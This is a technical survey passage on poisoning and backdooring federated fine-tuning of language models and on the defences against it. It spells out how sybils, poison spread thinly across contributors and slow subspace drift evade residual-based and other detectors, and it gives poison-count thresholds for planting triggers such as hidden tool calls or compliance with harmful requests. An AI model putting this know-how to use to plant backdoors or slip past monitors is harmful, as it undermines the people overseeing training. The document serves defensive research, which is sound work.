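*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) separates these two sources of error. If contributors send a running average of their gradients, called momentum, the error from noise disappears in the long run, but the error from heterogeneity remains. The paper also proves that a guarantee based only on $\kappa$ cannot be much better than the one above. For each $\kappa$, it constructs a rule and a problem with an error of that order, though other rules with the same $\kappa$ may do better.

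The exact bounds do not automatically transfer to every training method. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses a different optimiser and has a similar heterogeneity term in its guarantee. The paper notes that Karimireddy and colleagues' result concerns expected loss and does not prove that this term is the smallest possible under the error measure used in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*.

These lower bounds all concern a single joint model and its loss on honest data. They do not apply to CLAIR's separate models, and they do not limit how strong a backdoor can be, because a backdoor may leave the ordinary loss unchanged. They are also worst-case bounds, so a particular consortium may do better.

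If the model is large enough to fit all the honest contributors' data at once, the honest gradients are all zero at the best joint model, so $G$ can be zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum if $B^2$ and the poisoned share are small enough. They consider such a fit realistic for large neural networks. It is less plausible when two honest contributors give opposite preference labels to the same pair of answers, because no model can fit both.

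Trusted data can also help, because it gives the server information that the updates do not contain. The analysis by Ruan and colleagues excludes methods that use such data. In the single-weight example, a reliable test set that included the specialist's cases could show whether $\theta = 2.5$ is better than $\theta = 0$.

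## Poison spread over many contributors or many rounds

A residual can expose poison only if the server's estimate of the shared subspace describes the honest contributors. The estimate depends on the assumptions that few contributors are poisoned and that the subspace stays roughly where it was when the server estimated it. An adversary can break the first assumption by adding poisoned contributors or by getting a little poison into many contributors' data. Breaking the second takes many rounds, each of which moves the estimate slightly.

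### Enough copies become shared structure

The earlier comparison of penalties implies that Outlier Pursuit flags $k$ identical poisoned updates perpendicular to the honest subspace only if $\lambda$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. With more than $1/\lambda^2$ copies, it puts the poison in $L$.

If 100 contributors' honest updates are all identical and the server plans for at most five poisoned contributors, Xu and colleagues' formula sets $\lambda$ to about 0.19, so $1/\lambda^2$ is about 27. The server flags the poisoned contributors if there are 27 of them, but with 28 it flags nobody, and the poison becomes a second shared direction along which any contributor can send an update of any size without leaving a residual. Planning for 20 poisoned contributors makes things worse, because $\lambda$ falls to 0.096 and the program then puts even 80 identical honest updates in $C$.

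A better choice of $\lambda$ helps only up to the $1/(r+1)$ limit. If 100 honest contributors divide evenly among four directions, 25 poisoners reach that limit.

### What an extra contributor costs

In a project that accepts anyone with an email address, those 25 contributors could be one person with 25 fake accounts, known as sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an adversary may need only a few. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest contributors, each with images of a single digit, and added sybils whose images of 1s were labeled 7.

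| Sybils | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on 1s | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Two sybils among twelve contributors were enough because they outnumbered the only honest contributor with examples of the digit 1. Fung and colleagues write that an attacker needs more influence on the target class than all the honest contributors to that class combined. In a language project, the equivalent target would be a rare language or a specialist topic with one or two honest contributors.

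Extra contributors are much harder for an adversary to gain in a consortium of known institutions. To control a second hospital, the adversary would have to break into its systems or recruit someone on its staff. But a small consortium has fewer honest members, so the adversary needs fewer compromised ones. With ten hospitals and four shared directions, two compromised members reach the limit, because the other eight supply only two per direction.

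The server's operator can make sybil attacks harder by verifying identities and limiting each verified person or organisation to one column of the contribution matrix, however many accounts they hold. The operator can also cap the weight of newcomers until they have a record. Attackers can still get around these measures. Fung and colleagues assume that their adversary can get past account verification by creating false accounts or taking over honest ones.

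Their own defence, FoolsGold, looks for sybils by adding up each contributor's updates over the rounds and comparing the totals by cosine similarity. It gives less weight to contributors whose totals point in similar directions. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of sybils, but it does need access to individual updates, so it can't be used with secure aggregation.

FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious, whereas a low-rank decomposition treats them as honest. Fung and colleagues reason that honest contributors have different data and so send more varied updates than sybils with a common goal. They report that FoolsGold worked for several distributions of data. In fine-tuning, though, honest contributors often train for the same task from the same starting point, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found their updates fairly similar. A server could still run both tests. FoolsGold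 would miss a lone poisoner because no other update closely matches theirs, but the decomposition may leave a residual. If a large group sends near-copies, there may be no residual, but FoolsGold could pick up their very high similarity.

The number of comparisons could be a problem in very large projects. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that it grows with the square of the number of contributors. With 80,000 contributors, there would be 3.2 billion pairs to compare.

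### A little poison in everyone's data

Poison can also reach many contributors without any of them being dishonest. Suppose four contributors would each send (3, 4, 0) without the poison, and poisoned data adds a total of 2 to the third weight. If one contributor has all the poisoned data, it sends (3, 4, 2) and stands out. If the data is spread evenly, all four send (3, 4, 0.5), so the matrix has rank 1 and no residuals. The average is still (3, 4, 0.5) in both cases.

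Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this kind of poisoning on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Ten contributors with similar data trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for 100 rounds to answer questions from two public datasets. Some of their training examples paired a trigger, either a rare string or an ordinary word, with a planted answer. The table shows how often triggered questions produced the planted answer. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that all contributors had equal amounts of data.

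| Placement of the poison | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data of one contributor | 1% | under 1% |
| 10% of the data of four contributors | 4% | over 60% |
| 2% of everyone's data | 2% | over 70% |
| 6% of everyone's data | 6% | about 95% |
| 10% of everyone's data | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |

Two per cent poison spread over all contributors had a stronger effect than twice that amount concentrated in four. Spreading the poison therefore seems to make a backdoor stronger as well as harder to trace. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

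Zhao and colleagues explain the effect as the accumulation of a weak signal. They model an affected contributor's update as a mixture of a task component, a backdoor component and noise. The backdoor components all point the same way, so averaging preserves them, while independent noise partly cancels. With 100 affected contributors, the average has ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of any one update. A decomposition also pools the columns, but it puts a pattern common to all of them in the low-rank part, $L$.

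To track the signal, Zhao and colleagues defined the backdoor direction as the difference between the mean update of affected contributors and that of clean ones, then measured how much of the combined update lay along it. This method can't be used for detection because it requires knowing who is affected. Some of the measured signal may also be chance, since two groups' means usually differ even without poison. The signal rose quickly, then faded slowly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fading to the model having already learned the backdoor. It then has little left to learn from poisoned examples, so affected and clean updates look alike again. A server that starts inspecting updates late in training could therefore miss a backdoor that is already in the model.

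Zhao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of updates, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half the contributors had poisoned data, but both failed when more than half did. Under FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median, attack success rose even when affected contributors were a minority. The study did not test a low-rank plus sparse decomposition, which might also find an affected minority, particularly when honest data is as uniform as in this experiment.

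### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or the share?

If a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples however much clean data there is, each contributor's share of the poison shrinks as a project grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed stayed nearly constant in centralized training. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

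Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

This applies most directly when a server pools the contributors' examples and trains on them centrally. If 200 poisoned examples were split evenly among 100 contributors, each would have two, far too few to affect a column noticeably. In federated averaging, by contrast, adding honest contributors dilutes the poison within a round, though contributors may reuse the poisoned examples in every round. In a central run with batches of $b$ examples and step size $\eta$, a poisoned example with gradient $g$ moves the weights by about $\eta g/b$ each time it is used, and extra clean data adds more steps without shrinking that one. In a federated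 round with $K$ equally weighted contributors, the same example moves its contributor's weights by $\eta g/b$ but the average by only $\eta g/(bK)$. Zhao and colleagues always used ten contributors, so their results do not show how strong this dilution is.

Several findings by Souly and colleagues also suggest caution. Attacks needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates and mostly failed when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning. Enough later training on clean data reduced attack success to almost zero. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. Federated averaging interrupts such a sequence after every round.

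The number required also varies widely with the behaviour and the training set-up:

- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), average attack success rose from 31 per cent with 15 poisoned examples to 92 per cent with 23.
- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.
- *SilentCall* (2026) trained a model to make hidden tool calls, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor. The number mattered there too, and the share did not.

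*Phantom Transfer* (2026) is an exception. It studies poison that changes how a model talks about a chosen subject, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. So more clean data does help against at least one kind of poison.

Later training can also affect whether a backdoor survives. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning at most 0.01 per cent of a model's pretraining data left a trigger that worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training.

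### Inspecting the data and its sources

Dispersed poison leaves little trace in any one update, so inspecting the data is more promising. In federated learning, only the contributors can do this. ProtegoFed, a gradient-clustering filter by Zhao and colleagues, relies on them to inspect their data, but it assumes that every contributor and the server are honest. Data inspection can also fail; *Phantom Transfer* is subtitled "Data Poisoning can Survive Data-Level Defences".

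Records of where the data came from would help, because dispersed poison may have a common origin. Suppose a hundred contributors each took 2 per cent of their examples from the same poisoned public dataset. Grouping the examples by source instead of by contributor would put the poison in one column that contains nothing else, rather than spreading it thinly over a hundred. A server that computes the updates itself can regroup the examples this way. In federated learning, contributors could train a separate small update for each of their main sources, but this would take more computation and make the columns noisier.

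### Moving the subspace slowly

Some servers estimate the shared subspace from past rounds. Honest updates change as training proceeds, so these servers have to keep re-estimating the subspace, and an adversary can exploit these repeated estimates.

As a rough model, suppose the server accepts any update within six degrees of its current estimate, honest updates stay at zero degrees, and the adversary always sends updates six degrees beyond the estimate. If poison has weight $w$ in each re-estimation, an estimate at angle $a$ moves to $w(a+6)$. With $w = 0.2$, the estimate never gets beyond 1.5 degrees. With $w = 0.6$, it reaches seven degrees after three re-estimations. The honest updates are then more than six degrees away, so the server rejects them and accepts only the poisoned ones, and nothing pulls the estimate back. In ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions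 of greatest variance, an update's weight grows with the square of its length, so a few long updates can give poison a large $w$. Capping the length of updates makes this harder.

In network security, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of poisoning a detector that used PCA to learn the normal pattern of traffic in a backbone network and raised an alarm when the residual was large. The attacker planned to flood part of the network and added extra traffic while the detector was learning, so that the PCA subspace rotated towards the later attack. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives a full account of the experiments.

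With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks. When the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10 per cent for one week, it missed 28 per cent. In the slow version, called "Boiling Frog", the load grew by a fixed percentage each week and the detector retrained weekly. At 5 per cent growth, it missed half of all attacks after three weeks. At 15 per cent, it missed more than 70 per cent. To make the detector miss half of all attacks after a single week, the adversary would have needed to raise the load by about 18 per cent.

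Before retraining, the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged, but on the slower schedules this removed only about 5 per cent of the poison. Counting more directions as normal did not help either, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008).

Nelson simulated the traffic for the multi-week tests because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even without poison. Federated fine-tuning may have a similar problem, since honest updates also change over time. It is less clear that drift attacks work as well in federated fine-tuning. In the one drift test described earlier, SpectralKrum's accuracy was no lower than without an attack, but the test did not measure how far the subspace had moved.

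### A robust replacement for PCA

Rubinstein and colleagues' remedy, also called Antidote, replaces the variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot dominate. This measure is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1. Changing the 5 to 100 leaves it at 1 but raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 43.6. Antidote searches for the directions with the greatest spread by this measure, and it also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

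Against single-week poisoning, Antidote missed about half as many attacks as the original detector. On the two slowest schedules, with growth of 1 and 2 per cent a week, it missed fewer than 20 per cent after ten weeks. At 2 per cent growth, the original detector missed more than half by then. On the faster schedules, Antidote's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because it flagged the growing poison as abnormal and excluded more of it from the next week's training data. With no poison, Antidote performed slightly worse than the original.

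If more than half the contributors have no component along some direction, the median-based spread in that direction is zero, however large the other contributors' components are. The measure therefore ignores that minority, whether its members are poisoners or honest contributors. This difficulty matters more for a contribution matrix than for network traffic.

### Subspace estimation with malicious participants

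Antidote was tested against particular attacks, and its results do not guarantee anything about others. Singh and Vaswani (2023) prove a guarantee in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* against adversaries who can collude and who know the algorithm and all the data. In their method, Subspace-Median, each participant estimates the entire $r$-dimensional subspace from their own data. The server then looks for an estimate near the middle of those it receives.

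The server converts each participant's basis $U_k$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, into the projection matrix $U_kU_k^\top$, which is the same for every basis of the subspace. It needs this step because taking a median of the basis vectors directly would treat different bases of the same subspace as different. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) span the same line but average to zero. The server then computes the geometric median of the projection matrices and returns whichever participant's subspace is closest to that median.

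Singh and Vaswani measure the distance between two subspaces by $\|(I - U_1U_1^\top)U_2\|_F$, which for two lines is the sine of the angle between them. If at most 40 per cent of participants are malicious and each honest estimate is very likely to be within a distance $\delta$ of the true subspace, the result is within $23\delta$ of it with a certain probability. When the subspaces are lines, this bound is informative only if the honest estimates are within about 2.5 degrees of the true line, because at larger errors $23\delta$ exceeds 1, the greatest possible distance.

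The probability also depends on the share of malicious participants. Suppose there are 100 participants and each honest estimate has a 1 per cent chance of missing the target accuracy. If the geometric median algorithm fails a tenth of the time, the guarantee holds with probability about 0.9 when 20 participants are malicious. With 40, the proven probability is only 0.53.

The 40 per cent limit is far above the shares that Outlier Pursuit and CLAIR provably tolerate, because the theorem assumes much more about honest participants. Each must estimate the whole subspace accurately on their own. In the analysis, this requires that participants have similarly distributed data and that the $r$ main directions are clearly stronger than the rest. A single flattened update supplies only one direction. LoRA adapters fit better, because the row space of each $A_k$ is already an $r$-dimensional subspace,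 and the server could take the median of these subspaces.

Contributors with little data could combine their estimates in groups before the server takes the median. If 100 participants form 20 groups of five, each participant needs only a fifth as much data, but the tolerated share of malicious participants falls from 40 to 8 per cent because one malicious member can corrupt a group's estimate.

If a server runs Subspace-Median afresh in each round, an adversary cannot gradually shift a subspace estimate carried over from earlier rounds, but earlier poison may still have changed the model from which honest contributors start. Sybils can exceed the 40 per cent limit, so an open project would still need identity checks. Dispersed poison does not have to exceed that limit, because if everyone's data contains the same 2 per cent of poison, the honest estimates share a subspace that includes its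 effect, and the median reproduces that subspace accurately.

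## Tests that work on updates inside the shared subspace

To catch poison that leaves no residual, a server needs other information. It can check where an update lies within the shared subspace, compare it with known examples of poisoned adapters, ask contributors to inspect their own training data, or test updates and models against trusted data. Each option depends on its own assumption, and few of the published methods have been tested against an adversary who knew how they worked.

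### Robust averaging in a few coordinates

Only $r$ numbers are needed to describe an update's position within an $r$-dimensional subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the numbers for update $x_i$ are $z_i = U^\top x_i$. For the five contributors on one line, these numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and −5, so the reversed update stands out even though its residual is zero. The server can apply a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the $z_i$ and multiply the result by $U$ to get a full update.

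Having fewer coordinates limits how much error can build up. Suppose the honest values in each coordinate are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the contributors are poisoned. The poisoned values move the median furthest when they all lie on the same side. A fraction $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ of the honest values then lies below it, which for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ puts it $0.066\sigma$ from where it should be. If this happens in every coordinate, the total error is

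$$0.066\,\sigma\sqrt{d} \ \text{ over } d \text{ weights, but only } \ 0.066\,\sigma\sqrt{r} \ \text{ in the subspace.}$$

That is $23.9\sigma$ with 131,072 weights and $0.15\sigma$ with five shared directions. Sampling error adds to this and grows at the same rates. This is a worst-case calculation, so it also covers an adversary who knows the rule, provided the poison has not distorted the server's estimate of the subspace.

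Small deviations in every weight can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) included an attack called ALIE in *SoK*, their benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences on image classifiers. ALIE keeps each weight within a narrow band around the honest contributors' mean. It lowered accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) from 95.1 to 57.6 per cent, averaged over the defences. It had almost no effect on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and they attribute this to the attack's formula producing too small a deviation.

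Projection removes only the error from outside the subspace. If honest contributors differ by $10\sigma$ along each of the five shared directions, the median's error inside the subspace is about $1.5\sigma$ with or without projection. The lower bounds for heterogeneous data limit how far any rule can reduce that error.

The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary within a subspace. For the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), it is (0, 0). If the server turns the axes by 45 degrees, takes the median and turns them back, it gets (1, 1). The geometric median and centred clipping do not depend on the axes. If the server drops the residuals, it loses whatever honest contributors learned outside the subspace, so it may be better to average them separately with a cap on their length.

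This approach has little experimental support so far. SpectralKrum, which runs Krum inside an estimated subspace, was slightly less accurate than ordinary Multi-Krum even against an attack designed with its residual check in mind.

### Divide-and-conquer

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defence (DnC), as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server picks a random subset of the weights to save computation and subtracts the mean update. It then finds the single direction in which the centred updates vary most and scores each contributor by how far their update lies along it. The server discards the highest scorers and averages the remaining updates. The number it discards is proportional to the number of malicious contributors it expects.

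In the five-contributor example the mean is 1, so the centred values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and −6, and DnC discards the poisoner first. Subtracting the mean makes this possible. If the poisoner's value is −4 instead of −5, Outlier Pursuit cannot separate it from an honest 4 because it ignores signs. DnC subtracts the new mean of 1.2 and gives the poisoner a score of 5.2 and the honest contributor 2.8.

DnC can fail when honest updates differ from each other more than the poisoned update differs from their average. Suppose four honest contributors send (−10, 0), (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0), and a poisoner sends (0, 3). The updates vary most along the first axis, where the poisoner scores zero, the lowest score of the five. DnC would instead discard the contributor who sent (−10, 0) or the one who sent (10, 0). It also discards someone in every round, even rounds without poison.

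*Safe-FedLLM* reports a test of DnC on LoRA updates. Ten contributors fine-tuned a language model, three of them on harmful answers. The model's score was the percentage of its responses to harmful requests that a classifier labelled safe. Averaged over four combinations of datasets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9 without malicious contributors, 34.9 with them under FedAvg and 63.9 with DnC, so DnC recovered about half of the drop. On Llama 3.1 8B, DnC made almost no difference, with corresponding scores of 64.5, 10.2 and 10.8.

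The malicious contributors in that test trained normally on bad data and did not try to evade DnC. The *SoK* benchmark includes several attacks designed to get past distance-based rules such as Krum, but its taxonomy lists none designed specifically to evade DnC.

### A classifier trained on poisoned adapters

A server with labelled examples of honest and malicious updates does not have to assume that poison is rare or unusual. In Safe-FedLLM, it trains a linear classifier, called a probe, before the federated run starts. The probe's input $\tilde x$ is the change in the $B$ factors of the model's first layer, flattened and scaled to length 1, and its output is

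$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a^\top \tilde x + c)}} ,$$

the estimated probability that the update is malicious. Training sets the vector $a$ and the number $c$. Reversing an update changes the sign of $a^\top \tilde x$, so the probe can tell an honest update from its opposite, which a residual test cannot do.

Of the three versions, the step-level version scores the adapter after each local training step, and the client-level version scores only the finished update. In the shadow-level version, each contributor also trains a second adapter that is used only for the probe and never enters the joint model. All three turn the scores into a weight for each contributor. In the shadow-level version the weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of steps that the probe flags, so a contributor with half their steps flagged gets a weight of 0.008. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2,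 the server skips the round.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses when three of the ten contributors are malicious. The malicious contributors used BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful answers, and the honest ones used either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, which are collections of chatbot conversations.

| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
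|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, nobody malicious | 75.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| FedAvg | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Best of seven existing defences | 20.6 | 7.7 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Step-level probe | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Client-level probe | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
| Shadow-level probe | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

The shadow-level probe restored safety almost completely in all four cases. On Llama it caught at least 99.3 per cent of malicious updates and flagged at most 0.6 per cent of honest ones, even when half the contributors were malicious and methods that rely on an honest majority could not be expected to work. The other two versions also caught nearly all malicious updates on Llama, but they flagged 2.5 to 18 per cent of honest ones. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, they did worse than the best existing defence.

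*Safe-FedLLM* acknowledges three limits:

- Contributors must start from the same random LoRA initialization that the server used to train the probe. This is easy to arrange when the server broadcasts the adapter but impossible for adapters that contributors have already finished.
- A probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another, so the server may need a new one for each model or checkpoint.
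- Honest and malicious updates both change as the joint model learns, and the precision of the step-level and client-level probes falls steadily over the rounds.

To deal with the third problem, the step-level and client-level versions fix each contributor's weight after round 20 of 100. A contributor who behaves well for 20 rounds and then turns malicious would keep a high weight. The shadow-level version avoids the drift because its extra adapter does not depend on the joint model, but it doubles GPU memory use, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. It also relies on contributors to run the extra adapter honestly, which is reasonable when somebody else has poisoned their data. A contributor who chooses what to send could misreport it.

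The tests did not include an adversary who knew about the probe. The labelled examples and the attack data were different entries from the same datasets, so the results do not show that the probe would detect kinds of harm absent from those examples. A backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger would be a much harder test.

### Horus and the choice between A and B

Horus examines $A$ instead of $B$ and needs no labelled examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, designed it for contributors who use different model architectures, whose updates a server cannot compare weight by weight. It uses only the singular values of each contributor's $A$, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$, from which it computes two quantities. With $\tilde\sigma_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, they are

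$$R_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde\sigma_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{r} \tilde\sigma_i \log \tilde\sigma_i .$$

$R_k$ is the share of the singular values' sum that comes from the $k$ largest, and the entropy $H$ is high when the values are nearly equal. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an $R_1$ of 0.8 and an $H$ of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give an $R_1$ of 0.4 and an $H$ of 1.09. A contributor's score is a weighted sum of how far $R_k$ and $H$ are from their averages for the round, and the server excludes contributors whose scores are above a chosen percentile.

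In tests on three image datasets with ten contributors, two of them malicious in each round, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and heterogeneity. On CIFAR-10, its average lead over the best alternative was 2.7 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from detection, because the paper's example threshold, the 95th percentile, excludes only one of ten contributors per round, whether two are poisoned or none.

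Scoring $A$ rather than $B$ made a large difference in these tests. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.4 per cent when Horus scored $A$, 37.6 per cent when it scored $B$ and 39.8 per cent when it scored both. The researchers found that $B$ varied so much among honest contributors that it caused false alarms. Experiments with language models favour $B$. Safe-FedLLM uses $B$, and when Zhao and colleagues looked for poisoned examples in the gradients of a model's last layer, they found all of them using $B$ and 37 per cent using $A$. The Horus tests used small image models with differing architectures, so they are a poor guide to which factor to examine in a language model.

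Horus can miss poison inside the shared subspace because a contributor who combines an ordinary $A$ with a harmful $B$ gets an ordinary score. Under FFA-LoRA, all contributors have the same $A$, so $A$ cannot distinguish them. Reversing the sign of $A$ also leaves its singular values unchanged. After detection, Horus weights the remaining contributors by how well their main direction matches the previous round's, but it takes the absolute value, so the opposite direction counts as a perfect match. A server that examines either factor must also check the product $BA$, because two harmless-looking factors can have a harmful product.

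Horus's accuracy was highest at ranks 8 and 16 and fell by one to two points at ranks 32 and 64 under an attack that spreads small changes over many weights. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the extra room that a higher rank gives an adversary. One of their six attacks, AGR-tailored, belongs to a family that adapts to the server's combination rule, but they describe no attack aimed at Horus's own score.

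### Contributors who agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), like FoolsGold, treats close agreement as a warning sign. It connects two contributors in a graph if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each contributor by three numbers: how many connections they have, how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, and how close they are to everyone else in the graph. The server clusters these descriptions and excludes anyone outside a cluster that contains more than half the contributors.

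Because the server clusters the descriptions, honest contributors do not have to resemble one another. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, six honest contributors have no connections, so they share the description (0, 0, 0) and form the majority cluster. The four malicious contributors are connected to each other, so they fall outside that cluster. In another example, the honest contributors are also closely connected, but the server can still separate the two groups because each honest contributor has five connections and each malicious contributor has three. The method does not need a residual because cosine similarity reflects direction within the shared subspace.

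When four of ten contributors were malicious and their backdoors made a Llama 2 model give insulting answers, FedGraph detected 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and excluded 2.3 per cent of honest ones. Two earlier defences, FLAME and FreqFed, detected 16 and 23 per cent and excluded about half of the honest updates.

FedGraph does much worse against a lone poisoner. With one malicious contributor, it caught only 30 to 40 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged about one in nine honest ones. The first example shows why. A single poisoner among unconnected honest contributors would also have the description (0, 0, 0). With three malicious contributors, FedGraph usually caught 73 to 80 per cent of malicious updates, but for one type of backdoor it caught 17 per cent, and that backdoor worked on 34 per cent of triggered inputs.

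Chen and colleagues argue that an informed adversary faces a trade-off, since using fewer contributors or less poisoned data weakens the backdoor. Under FedAvg, a single malicious contributor achieved an average success rate of only about 10 per cent, but that average includes one attack that reached 37 per cent and three that failed completely. The experiments varied the number of malicious contributors and the share of poisoned data, but none tested malicious contributors who knew about FedGraph and avoided resembling one another.

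### Filtering the training examples

ProtegoFed deals with dispersed poison by having contributors search their own examples before training. Each contributor computes the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the $B$ factor in the model's last layer, then converts it to the frequency domain, where backdoor examples tend to look alike. The contributor clusters the examples and sends the server the centre of the largest cluster. The server clusters these centres, averages the largest group and sends the average back. Each contributor then adds this shared centre to their own examples, clusters again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the shared centre.

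The exchange helps contributors whose data is mostly poisoned. On their own, they would mistake the poisoned cluster for the normal one, but the shared centre falls among their clean examples. When Zhao and colleagues distributed poison very unevenly, contributors found only about half of it working alone and nearly all of it with the shared centre.

In the main tests, 25 contributors each had a tenth of their data poisoned. ProtegoFed reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero for all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, whereas Krum left it above 90 per cent in 12 of them. The filter also worked on nine models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. When no data was poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, it sometimes discards a lot of clean data; with the smallest model, nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. Unusual but clean examples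 are presumably the most likely to be removed.

Although ProtegoFed assumes honest contributors, Zhao and colleagues also tested it with malicious ones, who skipped the filtering and sent the server misleading centres. Even when 40 per cent of contributors were malicious, the honest ones still found 99.5 per cent of the poison in their own data. But the malicious contributors' updates still entered the average, and the backdoor worked on 40 per cent of triggered inputs. Adding FreqFed, which filters updates, reduced that success rate to zero. FreqFed alone left it at about 98 per cent, because the honest contributors' data was poisoned too. A consortium worried about both poisoned data and malicious members therefore needs to filter both examples and updates.

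ProtegoFed is one of the few methods here whose developers tested it against an attack designed to evade it. The attack used a less uniform backdoor, which should be harder to recognise by frequency analysis, and the filter's detection rate fell to 62 per cent. But the backdoor worked on only 0.75 per cent of triggered inputs even without a defence. Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to be uniform to be effective, so evading the filter weakens the attack. The result fits that argument, but it comes from a single attempt at evasion by the defence's own developers.

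### Comparing updates with trusted data

In each round of FLTrust, the server trains on its small trusted dataset to get a reference update $g_0$ and gives contributor $i$, who sends $g_i$, a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the two, or zero if the similarity is negative. It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them:

$$S_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i .$$

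If the reference in the five-contributor example is (2, 0, 0), the four honest contributors score 1 and the reversed update scores 0, so the result is (2, 0, 0). A contributor gains no advantage by sending a longer update. FLTrust does not need an honest majority either, because the server's own data determines which direction is right.

It handles specialists badly, though. Suppose the reference data is entirely in English and a contributor's Welsh examples produce an update perpendicular to $g_0$. The contributor's trust score is then zero, so the joint model learns nothing from them. But an update made of a component along $g_0$ and a perpendicular poisoned component a third as long scores 0.95. The server can reduce the problem for Welsh contributors by including some Welsh in its reference data, but the poisoned update would still score highly.

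The *SoK* benchmark tested FLTrust and 16 other defences against the same 15 attacks, using two image datasets, two training procedures, and both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table shows averages for the plain mean and seven of the defences. Higher accuracy is better, as is a lower success rate for targeted attacks, which are mostly backdoors.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST (%) | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST (%) |
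|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| FoolsGold | 70.3 | failed to run | 47.9 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

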